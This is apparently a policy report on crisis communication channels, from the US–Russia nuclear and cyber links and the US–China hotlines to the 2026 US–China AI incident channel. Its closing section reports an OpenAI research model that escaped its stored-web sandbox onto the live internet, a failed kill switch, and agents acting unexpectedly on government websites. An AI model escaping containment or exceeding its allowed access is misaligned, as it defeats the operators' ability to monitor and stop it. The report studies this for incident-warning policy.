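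AI incidents would involve more parties. Suppose a criminal in one country downloads a Chinese model, runs it on a rented server in a second country, and loses control of it while it is breaking into hospitals in the United States. The United States might recognize the model and ask China about it, and China could truthfully answer that no Chinese person or company was involved in the attack. The government that could help would be that of the country where the server was.

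Attribution is much less of a problem when a government is reporting on a system from its own country. If an American developer loses control of a model, the developer knows whose model it is, and the US government can send a warning without proving anything about China. None of the known cyber messages reported on a system from the sender's own country. The 2016 exchange and the SolarWinds notice were both about attacks by someone else, so they are an imperfect guide to warnings about accidents. Some proposals for an AI channel exclude hostile acts.

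### Why the link stayed quiet

The absence of a legal duty cannot fully explain the low count. The Vienna Document and the Hague Code are not legally binding either, yet both produce far more messages because they specify which events or data governments should report and when. The 2013 measures left each government to decide whether an incident was serious enough to report, and officials who have to make that decision each time can usually find a reason to wait.

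Disputed attribution accounts for much of the delay in 2016, and it would discourage any government from sending a formal inquiry that it might later have to withdraw. But it does not explain why the United States and Russia so rarely used the link to ask questions, which was its stated purpose. A government can ask whether the other side knows anything about a server without first deciding who is guilty.

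Secrecy affected the two governments' behavior more than it affected the count of messages. The count comes from the center's director, so it should include messages that were never made public. But both countries spy over computer networks, and neither wants to explain its own operations. A victim may also delay an inquiry so that it can keep watching an intruder unnoticed.

The two governments also had other ways to talk. In 2021, after a ransomware attack shut down the Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the eastern United States, teams under Khramov and the White House official Anne Neuberger began regular consultations. By September they had revived cooperation under a 1999 treaty on criminal investigations, and the two countries' computer emergency response teams were exchanging information again. In January 2022 Russia arrested several members of REvil, a ransomware gang, and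 the FSB said it had acted on an American request.

That result was better than anything the center's cyber messages are known to have produced. The Americans sent evidence about particular suspects to people who could have them arrested, and both governments at that point wanted the gang stopped. The requests were also frequent enough to become routine. Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov said in 2021 that the two sides were sending each other inquiries, according to Interfax's *Russia, U.S. conducting cybersecurity dialogue*, but he would not discuss the answers.

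The White House ended these contacts in March 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and Khramov said in December 2025 that they had not resumed, according to TASS's *US not cooperating with Russia's Security Council on cybersecurity since 2022*. An earlier Russian complaint that Washington had closed the "communication channel" on cybersecurity seems to refer to these talks. The center's link to Moscow stayed open throughout.

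The use of other routes explains part of the low number of messages, particularly in 2021, but not in the years before, when the working group was frozen and the other lines were apparently not working well either. In September 2020 Putin publicly proposed keeping all three 2013 lines in "continuous and effective" operation, which suggests that they were not already operating that way. He also suggested an agreement on preventing cyber incidents, modeled on the 1972 agreement on incidents at sea. PIR Center found no public sign that the two governments ever seriously considered it.

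The lack of an agreed trigger for sending messages is the most convincing of these explanations, because it made the other problems worse. If the two sides had agreed, for example, to send an inquiry whenever an intruder reached a power grid's control systems, the sender would not have needed to name a culprit first, and the message would have looked less like an accusation.

### Two ways to read the record

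Gottemoeller and Zhukov count cyber among the center's successes and call the center "sufficiently adaptable" to new subjects. The claim has some merit. The United States and Russia added cyber incidents to an existing link without a new treaty or building. When the United States finally wanted to send a formal message, the link worked and Russia replied. The center then extended the work to dozens of other countries. An emergency line can also be worth having even if governments rarely use it.

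The less favorable reading is that states rarely use a link without agreed triggers. The fire alarm comparison fails here because there were many incidents to ask about. Between June 2013 and October 2016, hackers broke into many targets, including the State Department's own email system, and nobody used the link to ask about any of the break-ins. The first message came after four other warnings and was sent partly to answer a complaint about procedure.

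The first reading is correct that the center can take on a new subject quickly, and the addition of cyber supports the view that it could carry AI messages too. But the main question for AI is whether governments would send any, and the second reading is much better supported on that point. An agreement that authorized AI messages without requiring them would probably produce only a few, sent late and about incidents already in the news.

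Warnings about AI incidents might work somewhat better than warnings about cyber incidents, even without triggers. A government whose companies had lost control of an AI system would often want help stopping it, whereas a government that has ordered a hack wants it to go unnoticed. But the wish for help would have to outweigh embarrassment and the fear of exposing valuable technology, and an official alerted during the night might well wait until morning to see how the situation developed. A duty to report certain events in one's own country, whoever caused them, would leave that official less to decide.

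Inquiries would need a different rule. The 1976 codes required an urgent answer to certain questions, while the 2013 measures required no answer at all. A flat denial would not reassure the state that asked, since an innocent government and a guilty one would send the same words. It would be more useful to require the state receiving the inquiry to preserve a named server's records and report within a day whether the server was still running. Foreign engineers could partly check the answer by seeing whether attacks from that server had stopped.

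## Crisis lines between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have a hotline between their leaders, a telephone link between their defense ministries and regular military talks, but no center like the NRRC. In several crises since 1999, American officials called Beijing and found nobody willing to talk. A warning about an AI incident could also go unanswered, and how to prevent that depends on why Chinese officials would not talk.

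### The lines and the talks

Secretary of State Madeleine Albright and Chinese Foreign Minister Tang Jiaxuan announced the leaders' hotline in April 1998. Freeman and McFarland (2026), in *Seatbelts for Speeders*, trace the line to negotiations that followed a 1996 confrontation in the Taiwan Strait. President Clinton said it would "make it easier to confer at a moment's notice," according to Pacific Forum (2022).

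The Defense Telephone Link took longer to arrange. The United States suggested it in 2003, SpaceWar reported, but the two defense ministries signed an agreement only on February 29, 2008. A Pentagon spokesman called it a tool to "make contact quickly, clarify issues and avoid miscalculations," according to Defense News' *China, U.S. To Create Hot Line*. Defense Secretary Robert Gates made the first call that April. He spoke briefly with his counterpart, Liang Guanglie, and congratulated him on his promotion (Baker, 2008, *Gates Tests Phone Connection with China*).

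Karson and Koh's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* reports that a call on the link requires 48 hours' notice. The figure comes from outside analysts, not from either ministry, and it may describe how staff usually schedule a call between ministers rather than a fixed rule. Even so, if calls normally need two days' notice, the link works more like a system for booking appointments than like the Moscow link.

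The two countries signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement in January 1998. It provides for meetings but has no telephone line of its own. Officers discuss safety at sea and in the air, and review how well their crews have followed the rules for close encounters. In 2026 they met in Hawaii in May and in Shanghai from November 18 to 20, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026).

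| Arrangement | Date | Run by | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military Maritime Consultative Agreement | January 1998 | The two militaries | Regular talks on safety at sea and in the air |
| Leaders' hotline | April 1998 | The two presidents' offices | Urgent conversations between leaders |
| Defense Telephone Link | February 2008 | Pentagon and Chinese Defense Ministry | Calls between senior defense officials, with video since 2015 |
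| Memorandum on major military activities | 2014 | Pentagon and Chinese Defense Ministry | Voluntary notices of major military activities |
| Crisis communications working group | 2020 | Pentagon and Chinese Defense Ministry | Talks on how to communicate in a crisis |

The two countries have also had a cybercrime hotline since 2016. Their closest equivalent to the NRRC's notification agreements is the 2014 memorandum, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Memorandum of Understanding on Notification of Major Military Activities*. Its preamble refers to reducing "misunderstanding and miscalculation," much as the 1987 agreement with Moscow does. But the memorandum is not legally binding, and the two sides chose the telephone link as a way to share the information.

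The telephone link itself has a firmer basis in a 2008 agreement, which the State Department printed in its official treaty series, according to the catalog record for the U.S. Department of State's *Telecommunication* (2012). This has not helped much, because agreeing to install a telephone link does not oblige either government to answer calls on it.

### Four crises and a few other calls

In May 1999, American aircraft on a NATO mission bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three Chinese journalists. Washington said it was a mistake. Clinton tried to call President Jiang Zemin, who refused to speak to him for several days, according to Freeman and McFarland. China also suspended military contacts. Karson and Koh say the American calls went over the new hotline. Jiang knew Clinton wanted to talk, whichever line Clinton used, so better equipment would have made no difference.

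In April 2001, a US Navy surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter and made an emergency landing on the Chinese island of Hainan. The American ambassador, Joseph Prueher, called the Chinese Foreign Ministry, which took 12 hours to respond. The American Foreign Policy Council says that it took 12 hours before Prueher could meet anyone from the ministry, and that the Chinese military did not return calls either. Pacific Forum says the silence lasted 24 hours and quotes John Keefe, who worked at the embassy, calling it "the day of phone calls not returned."

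Karson and Koh say that calls on the leaders' hotline went unanswered, while Pacific Forum says that nobody used it. Pacific Forum is probably right, because the more detailed accounts describe an ambassador calling ministries, not one president calling another. If so, the collision is good evidence that Chinese ministries were slow to respond but doesn't show much about the hotline.

When House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in August 2022, neither Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin nor General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, could reach his Chinese counterpart, according to American accounts. Karson and Koh note that China never formally suspended the telephone link. Beijing did announce that it was canceling several other military dialogues, including the maritime talks.

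The best-documented case came on February 4, 2023, when an Air Force F-22 shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. U.S. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin called the Chinese defense minister, Wei Fenghe, on the telephone link within hours, but Wei declined to speak to him, according to Fortune's *U.S. military called China on a crisis hotline* (2023). The Chinese Defense Ministry did not deny this and said that the United States had "not created the proper atmosphere" for dialogue. Austin had given far less than 48 hours' notice, but Beijing's stated objection was political.

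Lesser incidents followed a similar course. In March 2009, Chinese vessels surrounded an American surveillance ship in the South China Sea. Kristen Gunness, then a Pentagon adviser, said in an Associated Press story that Setopati carried, "No one answered. It just rang." The two sides spoke roughly 24 hours later. In 2016, a Chinese ship seized an American underwater drone. The ship acknowledged radio messages asking for the drone's return but then ignored them, and the telephone link seems to have played no part in the incident.

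One call did get through at a dangerous moment. In the fall of 2020, Chinese leaders worried that President Trump might start a crisis with China before the US election. Milley used the telephone link to assure his counterpart that this would not happen. He knew what to say because experts and former officials in unofficial talks had already told the Pentagon about the Chinese fears.

The list probably makes China look less responsive than it is, because unanswered calls make the news and officials seldom publicize calls that settle minor problems. Most of the evidence also comes from current and former American officials, and several of the most quoted details come from the same Associated Press story. Still, the pattern is hard to dismiss, because Chinese officials have defended their refusals more often than they have disputed them.

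### Why the calls went unanswered

Chinese officials may not be allowed to answer. Freeman and McFarland describe a system in which orders travel down more easily than information travels up, and in which a junior official who dealt directly with a foreign government could face accusations of foreign influence. Nobody wants to speak to Washington until the leadership has settled on a response, which can take days. This fits the delays of 2001 and 2009. David Sedney, who negotiated the telephone link for the Pentagon, said that someone picked up American test calls, which suggests that the phone was staffed, but probably by people without permission to discuss anything.

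The need for clearance explains the other cases less well. Jiang had no superior to consult in 1999, though he may have wanted his colleagues' agreement. In 2023 the defense minister declined the call quickly, and his ministry gave a reason.

Other Americans think Beijing withholds contact as punishment. Ely Ratner, then a senior Pentagon official, told senators that China shuts channels to show displeasure and reopens them to show approval, according to The Standard. Events after the Pelosi visit support him. According to the U.S. Department of Defense, Beijing denied or ignored American requests for military talks until November 2023, when President Joe Biden got President Xi Jinping to agree to resume them. The two countries' top generals spoke by video that December, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, U.S. Restore Military Communications*, and the maritime talks resumed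 in April 2024. In November 2024, China's defense minister declined to meet Austin, the first such breakdown in a year, according to *China defense minister declines US meeting, breaking military talks* (Robertson, 2024).

Another explanation is that Washington sees a crisis line as a safety device, while many Chinese officials and scholars think it encourages risky American behavior by making it safer. Freeman and McFarland compare this to giving seatbelts to speeders. In The Christian Science Monitor's *US-China conundrum*, Michael Green, a former White House adviser on Asia, says the Chinese are wary of any step that might normalize conduct they consider provocative. Tan Kefei, a Chinese Defense Ministry spokesman, made a similar point publicly in 2021, when he objected to the United States talking about a hotline while building up its forces in the region (Carnegie Endowment, 2021).

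This would explain why China showed little urgency about surveillance ships and planes near its coast, since it wanted them to leave. It doesn't explain as well why China has been willing to keep negotiating new lines. Freeman and McFarland argue that Beijing values the negotiations, which help repair relations after a crisis, more than the lines themselves. They also cite Chinese writing that treats a crisis as a chance to show resolve and gain leverage, which a quick call might waste.

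Punishment seems the best explanation for China's unanswered calls in 2022 and 2023, and the need for clearance seems the best explanation for delays of 12 or 24 hours. China's suspicion of crisis lines probably made both more likely. Milley's call in 2020 still went through, although relations were very poor that year and the United States had closed a Chinese consulate. Freeman and McFarland think this was because China feared an American attack and wanted to know what Washington intended.

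That is mildly encouraging for AI warnings. If an American model were breaking into Chinese hospital networks, Beijing would badly want to know whether the attack was deliberate and how to stop it. It would have less reason to listen if the incident had happened on American servers and posed no immediate danger to China, or if the two governments were already arguing about the model.

Each explanation calls for a different remedy. If the problem is getting clearance to speak, a written message would help, because an officer can accept it without saying anything. Freeman and McFarland endorse a proposal by Christian Ruhl, a specialist in global risks, for a text-only hotline on which the recipient could acknowledge a message without formally replying. The NRRC's link to Moscow already carries text, and its watch officers could treat an acknowledgment from Beijing as routine. If Beijing is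 staying silent to punish Washington, no format will make it reply, although a written warning might still reach someone who could use it.

### The notices China does send

China's record looks better when the messages are routine, as with its launch notices to Russia. The border agreements of 1996 and 1997 go further. Gottemoeller and Zhukov explain that the first limits military exercises near the border and requires a yearly exchange of data on forces there. The second reduces forces within 100 kilometers of the border and allows four inspections a year. They add that notifications travel through "diplomatic channels or other means," so the agreements did not require China to set up a center.

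The exchanges show that the Chinese system can send sensitive military information to a foreign government on a schedule. But they followed a political settlement in which the parties agreed not to use their border forces against one another. Washington and Moscow exchanged notices before any such settlement, and did so because they were still enemies.

Beijing prefers to address political disputes before arranging how to manage crises, as it did on its borders. Chinese officials say that preventing a crisis matters more than managing one, and by prevention they largely mean removing its political causes. They see the main cause as Washington's failure to respect China's political system and what Beijing calls its core interests. American negotiators can hear this as a refusal to discuss anything until the United States gives way on Taiwan.

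China's preference for crisis prevention over crisis management is less of an obstacle to a notification center than to a hotline. The NRRC's messages are supposed to go out before anyone is alarmed, and a Chinese official could reasonably describe them as prevention. Regular notices about AI, such as announcements of planned security exercises, would fit that description too, but a warning about a runaway system would be closer to crisis management.

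Secrecy is a harder problem to solve. Wu Riqiang of Tsinghua University argues that China puts its ability to retaliate, and the secrecy that protects it, ahead of reassuring its rivals. Hu Bo of Peking University argues that China cannot be as open as the Soviet Union was because, unlike the Soviet Union, it is not the military equal of the United States. Both arguments help explain why Beijing tells Moscow about its launches under a formal agreement but won't promise Washington the same. They might also apply to AI if Chinese leaders believed that their laboratories were behind and that an incident report would reveal by how much.

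### The submarine test of July 2026

Beijing and Washington judged the few hours' notice of China's July 6 missile test very differently. Xinhua's *Chinese navy conducts test launch of strategic missile by submarine* (2026) reports that a nuclear submarine fired a missile with a dummy warhead into the Pacific at 12:01 p.m. The navy said it had notified "relevant countries" beforehand. Xinhua's *China's notification of submarine missile launch test shows openness, transparency* (2026) reports that Chen Xi, a Defense Ministry spokesperson, cited the notice as proof of the armed forces' openness.

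The State Department said China's notice before its Pacific submarine missile launch fell short of what established nuclear powers expect of one another (Frontado, 2026, *US says China gave only hours' warning before Pacific submarine missile launch*).

Both governments were describing the same message, and neither account is false. Noon in Beijing is midnight in Washington, so the notice would have reached Washington on the Sunday evening of the Independence Day weekend. An office with a night shift could easily have dealt with it. The navy called the launch a routine part of its annual training, so Beijing must have planned it well ahead and could have given more notice.

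### Stalled proposals and new promises

The Trump administration's proposals to the five nuclear powers included working groups, launch notices and crisis communication. By May 2026 they had "not yet gained consensus", according to a State Department statement quoted by the Congressional Research Service. It is unclear from this wording who objected. China is a likely objector to the launch notices, since it has declined them bilaterally, but any of the five could prevent consensus.

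The governments also disagree about who should take part in nuclear talks. The US secretary of state said in July that real arms control had to involve the United States, Russia and China. Russia wants Britain and France included, and China has stayed out of the talks altogether. In a rare point of agreement that bears directly on AI, the United States and China stated in 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Congressional Research Service could not establish whether either government had acted on the statement.

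Military communications have moved a little faster. After Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, the two governments said their militaries would sign a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible," according to Xinhua's *Chinese, U.S. militaries agree to strengthen crisis communication, prevention* (2026). They announced the AI incident channel at the same time. The one-page Chinese statement gave few details, as ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) noted.

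The crisis communications working group met in Washington on November 2 and 3. Officials discussed "additional channels" and faster ways to communicate, according to Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026). It was only the group's fourth meeting since it began in 2020, according to Global Times' *Chinese and US defense establishments maintain coordination on dialogues at different levels* (2026), although the Pentagon calls the meeting annual.

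In mid-November the memorandum was still under negotiation. According to the Russian magazine Profil's *США и Китай готовят меморандум для предотвращения военных инцидентов* (2026), the South China Morning Post's sources blamed the delay on disagreements inside the US administration, so Beijing was apparently not the main cause.

On November 19, Xi, Trump and Putin met in Shenzhen and issued a four-point declaration. The last point repeats that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promises a dialogue on nuclear risks. The full text, in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), does not mention launch notices or crisis lines, or set a date for the dialogue. Putin said afterward that nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*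 (2026).

At the summit, Xi also called for crisis communication and prevention mechanisms. His support matters because Chinese officials wait for clearance from above, but it does not show that anyone will answer in a crisis. Beijing has often been more willing to negotiate a line than to use it. Launch notices would be a better early test than another statement. The Chinese navy says that submarine tests are part of its yearly training, so there may well be another in 2027, and Washington will see whether it gets a day's notice or only a few hours.

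## The AI incident channel the United States and China agreed in 2026

The public record of the incident channel is one sentence in an American fact sheet and a nearly identical sentence in a Chinese statement. The two governments released these documents within a day of each other in late September 2026, at the end of Xi's state visit to Washington. They have since said a little about the channel's purpose, but almost nothing about how it would work.

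### From Beijing to New York

Trump visited Beijing from May 13 to 15, the first visit by an American president in nine years. He and Xi agreed to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability," according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026). It is unclear how much they settled on AI. Fudan University (2026) credited the summit with helping move the subject into "a more pragmatic framework." The specialists in DigiChina's forum *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* were more cautious about the new consultation channels, and the forum's introduction called the channels' promise "uncertain."

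On July 21 Reuters reported that the two governments were planning AI talks. Four of its sources expected Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent to lead the American side, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. Paul Triolo, a consultant, thought the two sides would try to agree on basic terms, "like what defines a frontier AI model." That would have been a sensible start, because a warning that a frontier model has escaped is hard to use if the recipient defines "frontier" differently. Chinese state media and commentators said Washington wanted to talk because it feared that China was pulling ahead, Asia Times (2026) reported, and they pointed to the AI partnerships China had just formed with 28 countries.

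The talks took place on September 20 at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters in Manhattan. Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer met Vice Premier He Lifeng to discuss AI, critical minerals and a trade truce that was about to expire, according to Al Jazeera's *US, China open high-level talks ahead of Trump-Xi summit* (2026). Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents and kept chip export controls out of the discussion. Stanciuc (2026) wrote in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that Beijing had not said whether it would accept.

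China's Commerce Ministry called the meeting the first AI dialogue under the two countries' "economic and trade consultation mechanism," according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The AI talks therefore began as a branch of the trade talks. Because this was the first dialogue, both governments wrote a few days later about the "next" exchange.

Xi and Trump discussed AI at the White House on September 24. Xi said the two countries should use their respective strengths instead of guarding against each other, and work together to prevent the misuse of AI. Trump replied that AI concerned the future of humanity and that they should keep talking, according to the Russian state agency Sputnik (2026).

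### Two texts

The White House published its account late on Friday, September 25, in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). China's cabinet, the State Council, published the Chinese version the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* quotes the relevant passages from both, which differ in only a few places.

| | White House | State Council |
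|---|---|---|
| Technology | "Super Intelligence (SI)" | "AI" |
| Dialogue | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agree on its "establishment" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

In both versions the governments agree to establish "a bilateral communication channel," so their negotiators probably agreed on that sentence. The White House also said the two leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence." The full Chinese list, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), does not include the term.

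The difference in terms is harmless in a summit statement because the Trump administration uses "SI" for all AI. But many researchers use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than people, and a translator in Beijing who took the word that way in a warning might mistake an ordinary malfunction for the start of a catastrophe.

The dates matter less. A meeting in October would have satisfied the American wording but not the Chinese.

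AI is seventh of the eight items on the Chinese list. The planned memorandum on military crisis communication appears separately, after the numbered items. The governments have not explained which of the two arrangements would cover an incident involving a military AI system.

### What the governments have not published

The day after the announcement, Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. This was still unclear seven weeks later. Public statements did not identify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

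The NRRC's link to Moscow shows how much is missing.

| | NRRC link to Moscow | AI incident channel |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Listed events, such as a planned missile launch | "Incidents," with no public definition |
| Operator | State Department and Russian Defense Ministry | Not public |
| Hours | Round the clock | Not public |
| Languages | Each side writes in its own | Not public |
| Response time | No deadline for answering ad hoc messages | Not public |
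| Legal form | Binding executive agreement | Two parallel statements; no signed text is public |

Some of these details may exist in private, just as Washington and Moscow kept their 1976 code words secret for decades. But in November Bessent was still describing what the channel should be able to do, which suggests that officials had not finished designing it.

The trigger for a warning has changed, at least in wording. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September the United States proposed alerts for AI incidents that amount to national security threats. The agreed texts refer only to "incidents." By November Bessent was speaking of "serious incidents," and EconoTimes reported that he wanted each side to be able to warn the other promptly about incidents involving its own models.

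Limiting the channel to the sender's own models would avoid the disputes over attribution that slowed the 2016 cyber messages. An American developer's model that copied itself to servers abroad would clearly qualify for a warning. The theft of a model's weights probably would too, if officials thought it serious enough. A Chinese model that criminals had downloaded and lost control of in the United States might not, because the U.S. government could reach the criminals but the model would not be American.

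A national security threshold would require officials to decide whether an incident threatened their own security, the other country's or both, when they might know very little about the other country's networks. They would also have to state in writing that one of their companies had endangered a rival. Officials would have less to argue about if the threshold were instead a list of observable events, such as a confirmed theft or the loss of monitoring.

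One episode from the summer would have tested any of these definitions. The Trump administration pressed the American developer Anthropic to disable two models worldwide after a hacking incident linked to China, according to the Washington Examiner. Bessent's description might cover this episode, because the models were American and the government evidently considered the matter serious. But the United States would have been sending the warning to the country it connected with the hacking.

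### What happened in November

On November 10, Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York that the leaders' coming meeting in Shenzhen would advance the AI dialogue, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command." He also confirmed that they had agreed to set up a direct channel for alerts.

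The dialogue probably did not meet that month as a separate event. Neither government appears to have announced a meeting, and on November 24 a photo caption in the Chinese outlet Caixin still described the dialogue as scheduled for November. The photo ran with a column by Abiri (2026), *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*.

By comparison, the new US–China Board of Trade met by video on November 13, and the Chinese Commerce Ministry announced the meeting within a week (Ng 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Officials would have had the same reason to publicize a successful round of AI talks. They may still have met quietly, or Washington may have counted the leaders' conversation as the promised exchange.

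Treasury Secretary Bessent led the American side at the September talks, and Vice Premier He Lifeng was the senior Chinese official there. Neither government seems to have said whether someone else would lead the AI discussions once they became a regular dialogue. Bessent and He can agree in principle to a warning channel, but they would need technical staff to work out what a warning contains.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen for about an hour on November 19. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for more communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks, and for AI to remain under human control. It does not mention the incident channel.

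Bessent reported a more specific result the next day. He told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions, and that "the SI should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Reuters, in AsiaOne, 2026). If he described it correctly, the understanding goes well beyond the 2024 statement on human control over nuclear weapons. But Xinhua reported only Xi's general appeal and did not mention military operations. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that more than a week later neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

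The understanding could make some warnings more awkward. Suppose an American military system attacked a Chinese network without anyone ordering it to. To calm Beijing, Washington would have to say that no human had approved the attack, which would mean admitting that it had failed to keep the promise Bessent described. The warning would still be worth sending, because Beijing would otherwise assume the attack was deliberate. But officials might spend too long on the wording.

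Nothing made public in November settled what would trigger the channel, who would operate it or what format it would use. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Reasons and doubts

Bessent argues that the dialogue will guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems." Beijing has called it an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). This purpose is broader and more optimistic than crisis warning, and it fits China's preference for talks that improve relations in general. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing research institute, told the Associated Press that the summit's emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis mechanisms suggested an effort to make stability "more durable and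 institutionalized," as ABC News reported.

Trump's own statements are one reason to doubt the channel. When he and Xi agreed on the alert system in September, he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership in AI. He has repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026).

These views don't rule out a useful channel. A government can tell another about an accident without regulating anyone, and a president who thinks catastrophe unlikely may still want to avoid a war over a malfunction. Trump's reluctance would matter more if the channel depended on new rules requiring companies to report incidents to Washington. That reluctance would also make the dialogue hard to extend. Abiri proposes that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a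 system, which is close to what Trump said he did not want.

Another limit comes from Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, who supports dialogue with other countries but wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance," as Stan reported. A channel between two governments is hardly global governance. His objection would apply more strongly to a plan to let other countries join or to have an international body receive the warnings.

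The dispute over chips is the more immediate threat. On November 16, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those in overseas data centers where Chinese customers rent computing power. Bessent then said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because this was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. On November 12, a China Daily editorial (2026) had criticized Washington for promoting cooperation on AI while limiting high-tech exports to China.

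The complaint has some political force, but the two policies are compatible. The United States and the Soviet Union exchanged launch notices while each tried to build better missiles. The new restrictions also did not stop Xi from going ahead with the meeting and raising AI safety there. It is much less certain that lower-level officials would keep sending warnings during a worse dispute, since Beijing has often suspended military contacts to show displeasure.

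On November 9 of the same month, six countries and ten companies signed a wider agreement, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The signatories, which include France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, promised to share alerts about serious incidents but set no deadlines. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The Paris Call therefore includes some of the companies that would notice an incident first, but not the two governments most likely to mistake one for an attack, which the US–China channel connects. A company that signed could alert the French government about a runaway model before anyone alerted the Chinese government.

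### The Treasury's role

The NRRC is part of the State Department, but Treasury Secretary Bessent proposed the incident channel and has been its main public advocate, most likely because he already had regular talks with He Lifeng. The Treasury will not necessarily run the channel. One of the two chief American negotiators in 1987 was a Pentagon official, and Reagan still put the center in the State Department.

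Starting with Bessent and He has some advantages. Past American calls to Beijing went unanswered partly because the officials who received them lacked permission to speak, and a vice premier can get a decision from Xi more easily than a duty officer can. Their talks also continued through a year of disputes over tariffs and chips. But like a hotline, a personal connection between two senior politicians depends on both being available, and Bessent will leave office when the administration changes, if not before.

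If the Treasury operated the channel, it would need staff who could receive a message in Chinese at any hour and find someone to interpret it. The NRRC already has night shifts and procedures for handling messages, but it lacks Mandarin speakers. The simplest arrangement would be for Bessent to finish negotiating and for the State Department's watch officers to handle the messages. The administration has not said that it plans to do this.

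Other departments would also have to be involved. CAISI, which would probably help assess a warning, is part of the Commerce Department, which also restricts chip exports to China. Bessent has publicly disagreed with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick over those restrictions, although he has since played down the disagreement. The Pentagon is negotiating its own memorandum on crisis communication. Beijing could have a Treasury contact for AI, a Pentagon contact for military emergencies and no clear instruction about which to use when an AI agent attacks a military network.

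The channel's connection to trade talks is a greater risk to it than the choice of department. The tariff truce runs until January 10, 2027, and Reuters expects the Miami meeting to decide whether it continues. If the truce collapsed, the consultations that produced the AI dialogue might also stop before the two governments had agreed on what would trigger a warning or what format it would take. Bessent and He could reduce this risk by signing a short, separate agreement on the channel, as the United States and the Soviet Union did for missile launch notices in 1988.

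## How a loss-of-control report would travel from a laboratory to another government

An OpenAI research model gained limited access to the internet on September 20, 2026, the day Bessent proposed an AI alert system to He Lifeng in Manhattan. OpenAI made the event public on September 25, the day the White House announced the incident channel. Even if the channel had already been running, a warning might not have reached it, because OpenAI would first have had to tell the government, and officials would then have had to decide that China should know.

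### What OpenAI disclosed

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes how the company responded by pausing training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1. OpenAI now trains them without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

OpenAI's first account came much sooner. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), OpenAI had been training an agent on a search task using a stored copy of the web, but the agent got onto the live internet and used a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run and then extended the pause to its other top models.

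OpenAI had relied on a safety case, an evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough to run. It rested on two assumptions, that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded. The first was wrong. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* reported that a kill switch had failed too, though the company still stopped the run. If loss of control means operators cannot readily stop a system, this was a borderline case.

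OpenAI published its report on September 25, according to the Japanese technology site TECH+ (2026). It is unclear whether the company told any government first. The same day, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had interacted with several US government websites in unexpected ways, according to AP's *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites*.

Five days is quick for a company investigating its own failure. It also fits a voluntary schedule OpenAI had announced on September 16 for publishing straightforward cases within six business days. Chinese officials could read the report as soon as anyone else. OpenAI had stopped the run by then, so the officials could learn from the event but had nothing left to contain.

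### Noticing the event and deciding to report it

Usually only the developer can notice that a model in training has accessed a system it shouldn't have. American law sets no deadline for detecting this, and some events have gone unnoticed or undisclosed for months.

OpenAI released six incident reports on September 16. In *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, Fried and Sabin (2026) date the earliest case to the previous October. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* describes the six as behavior the company had observed in the last six months. If both accounts are right, OpenAI took at least four months to notice the earliest case.

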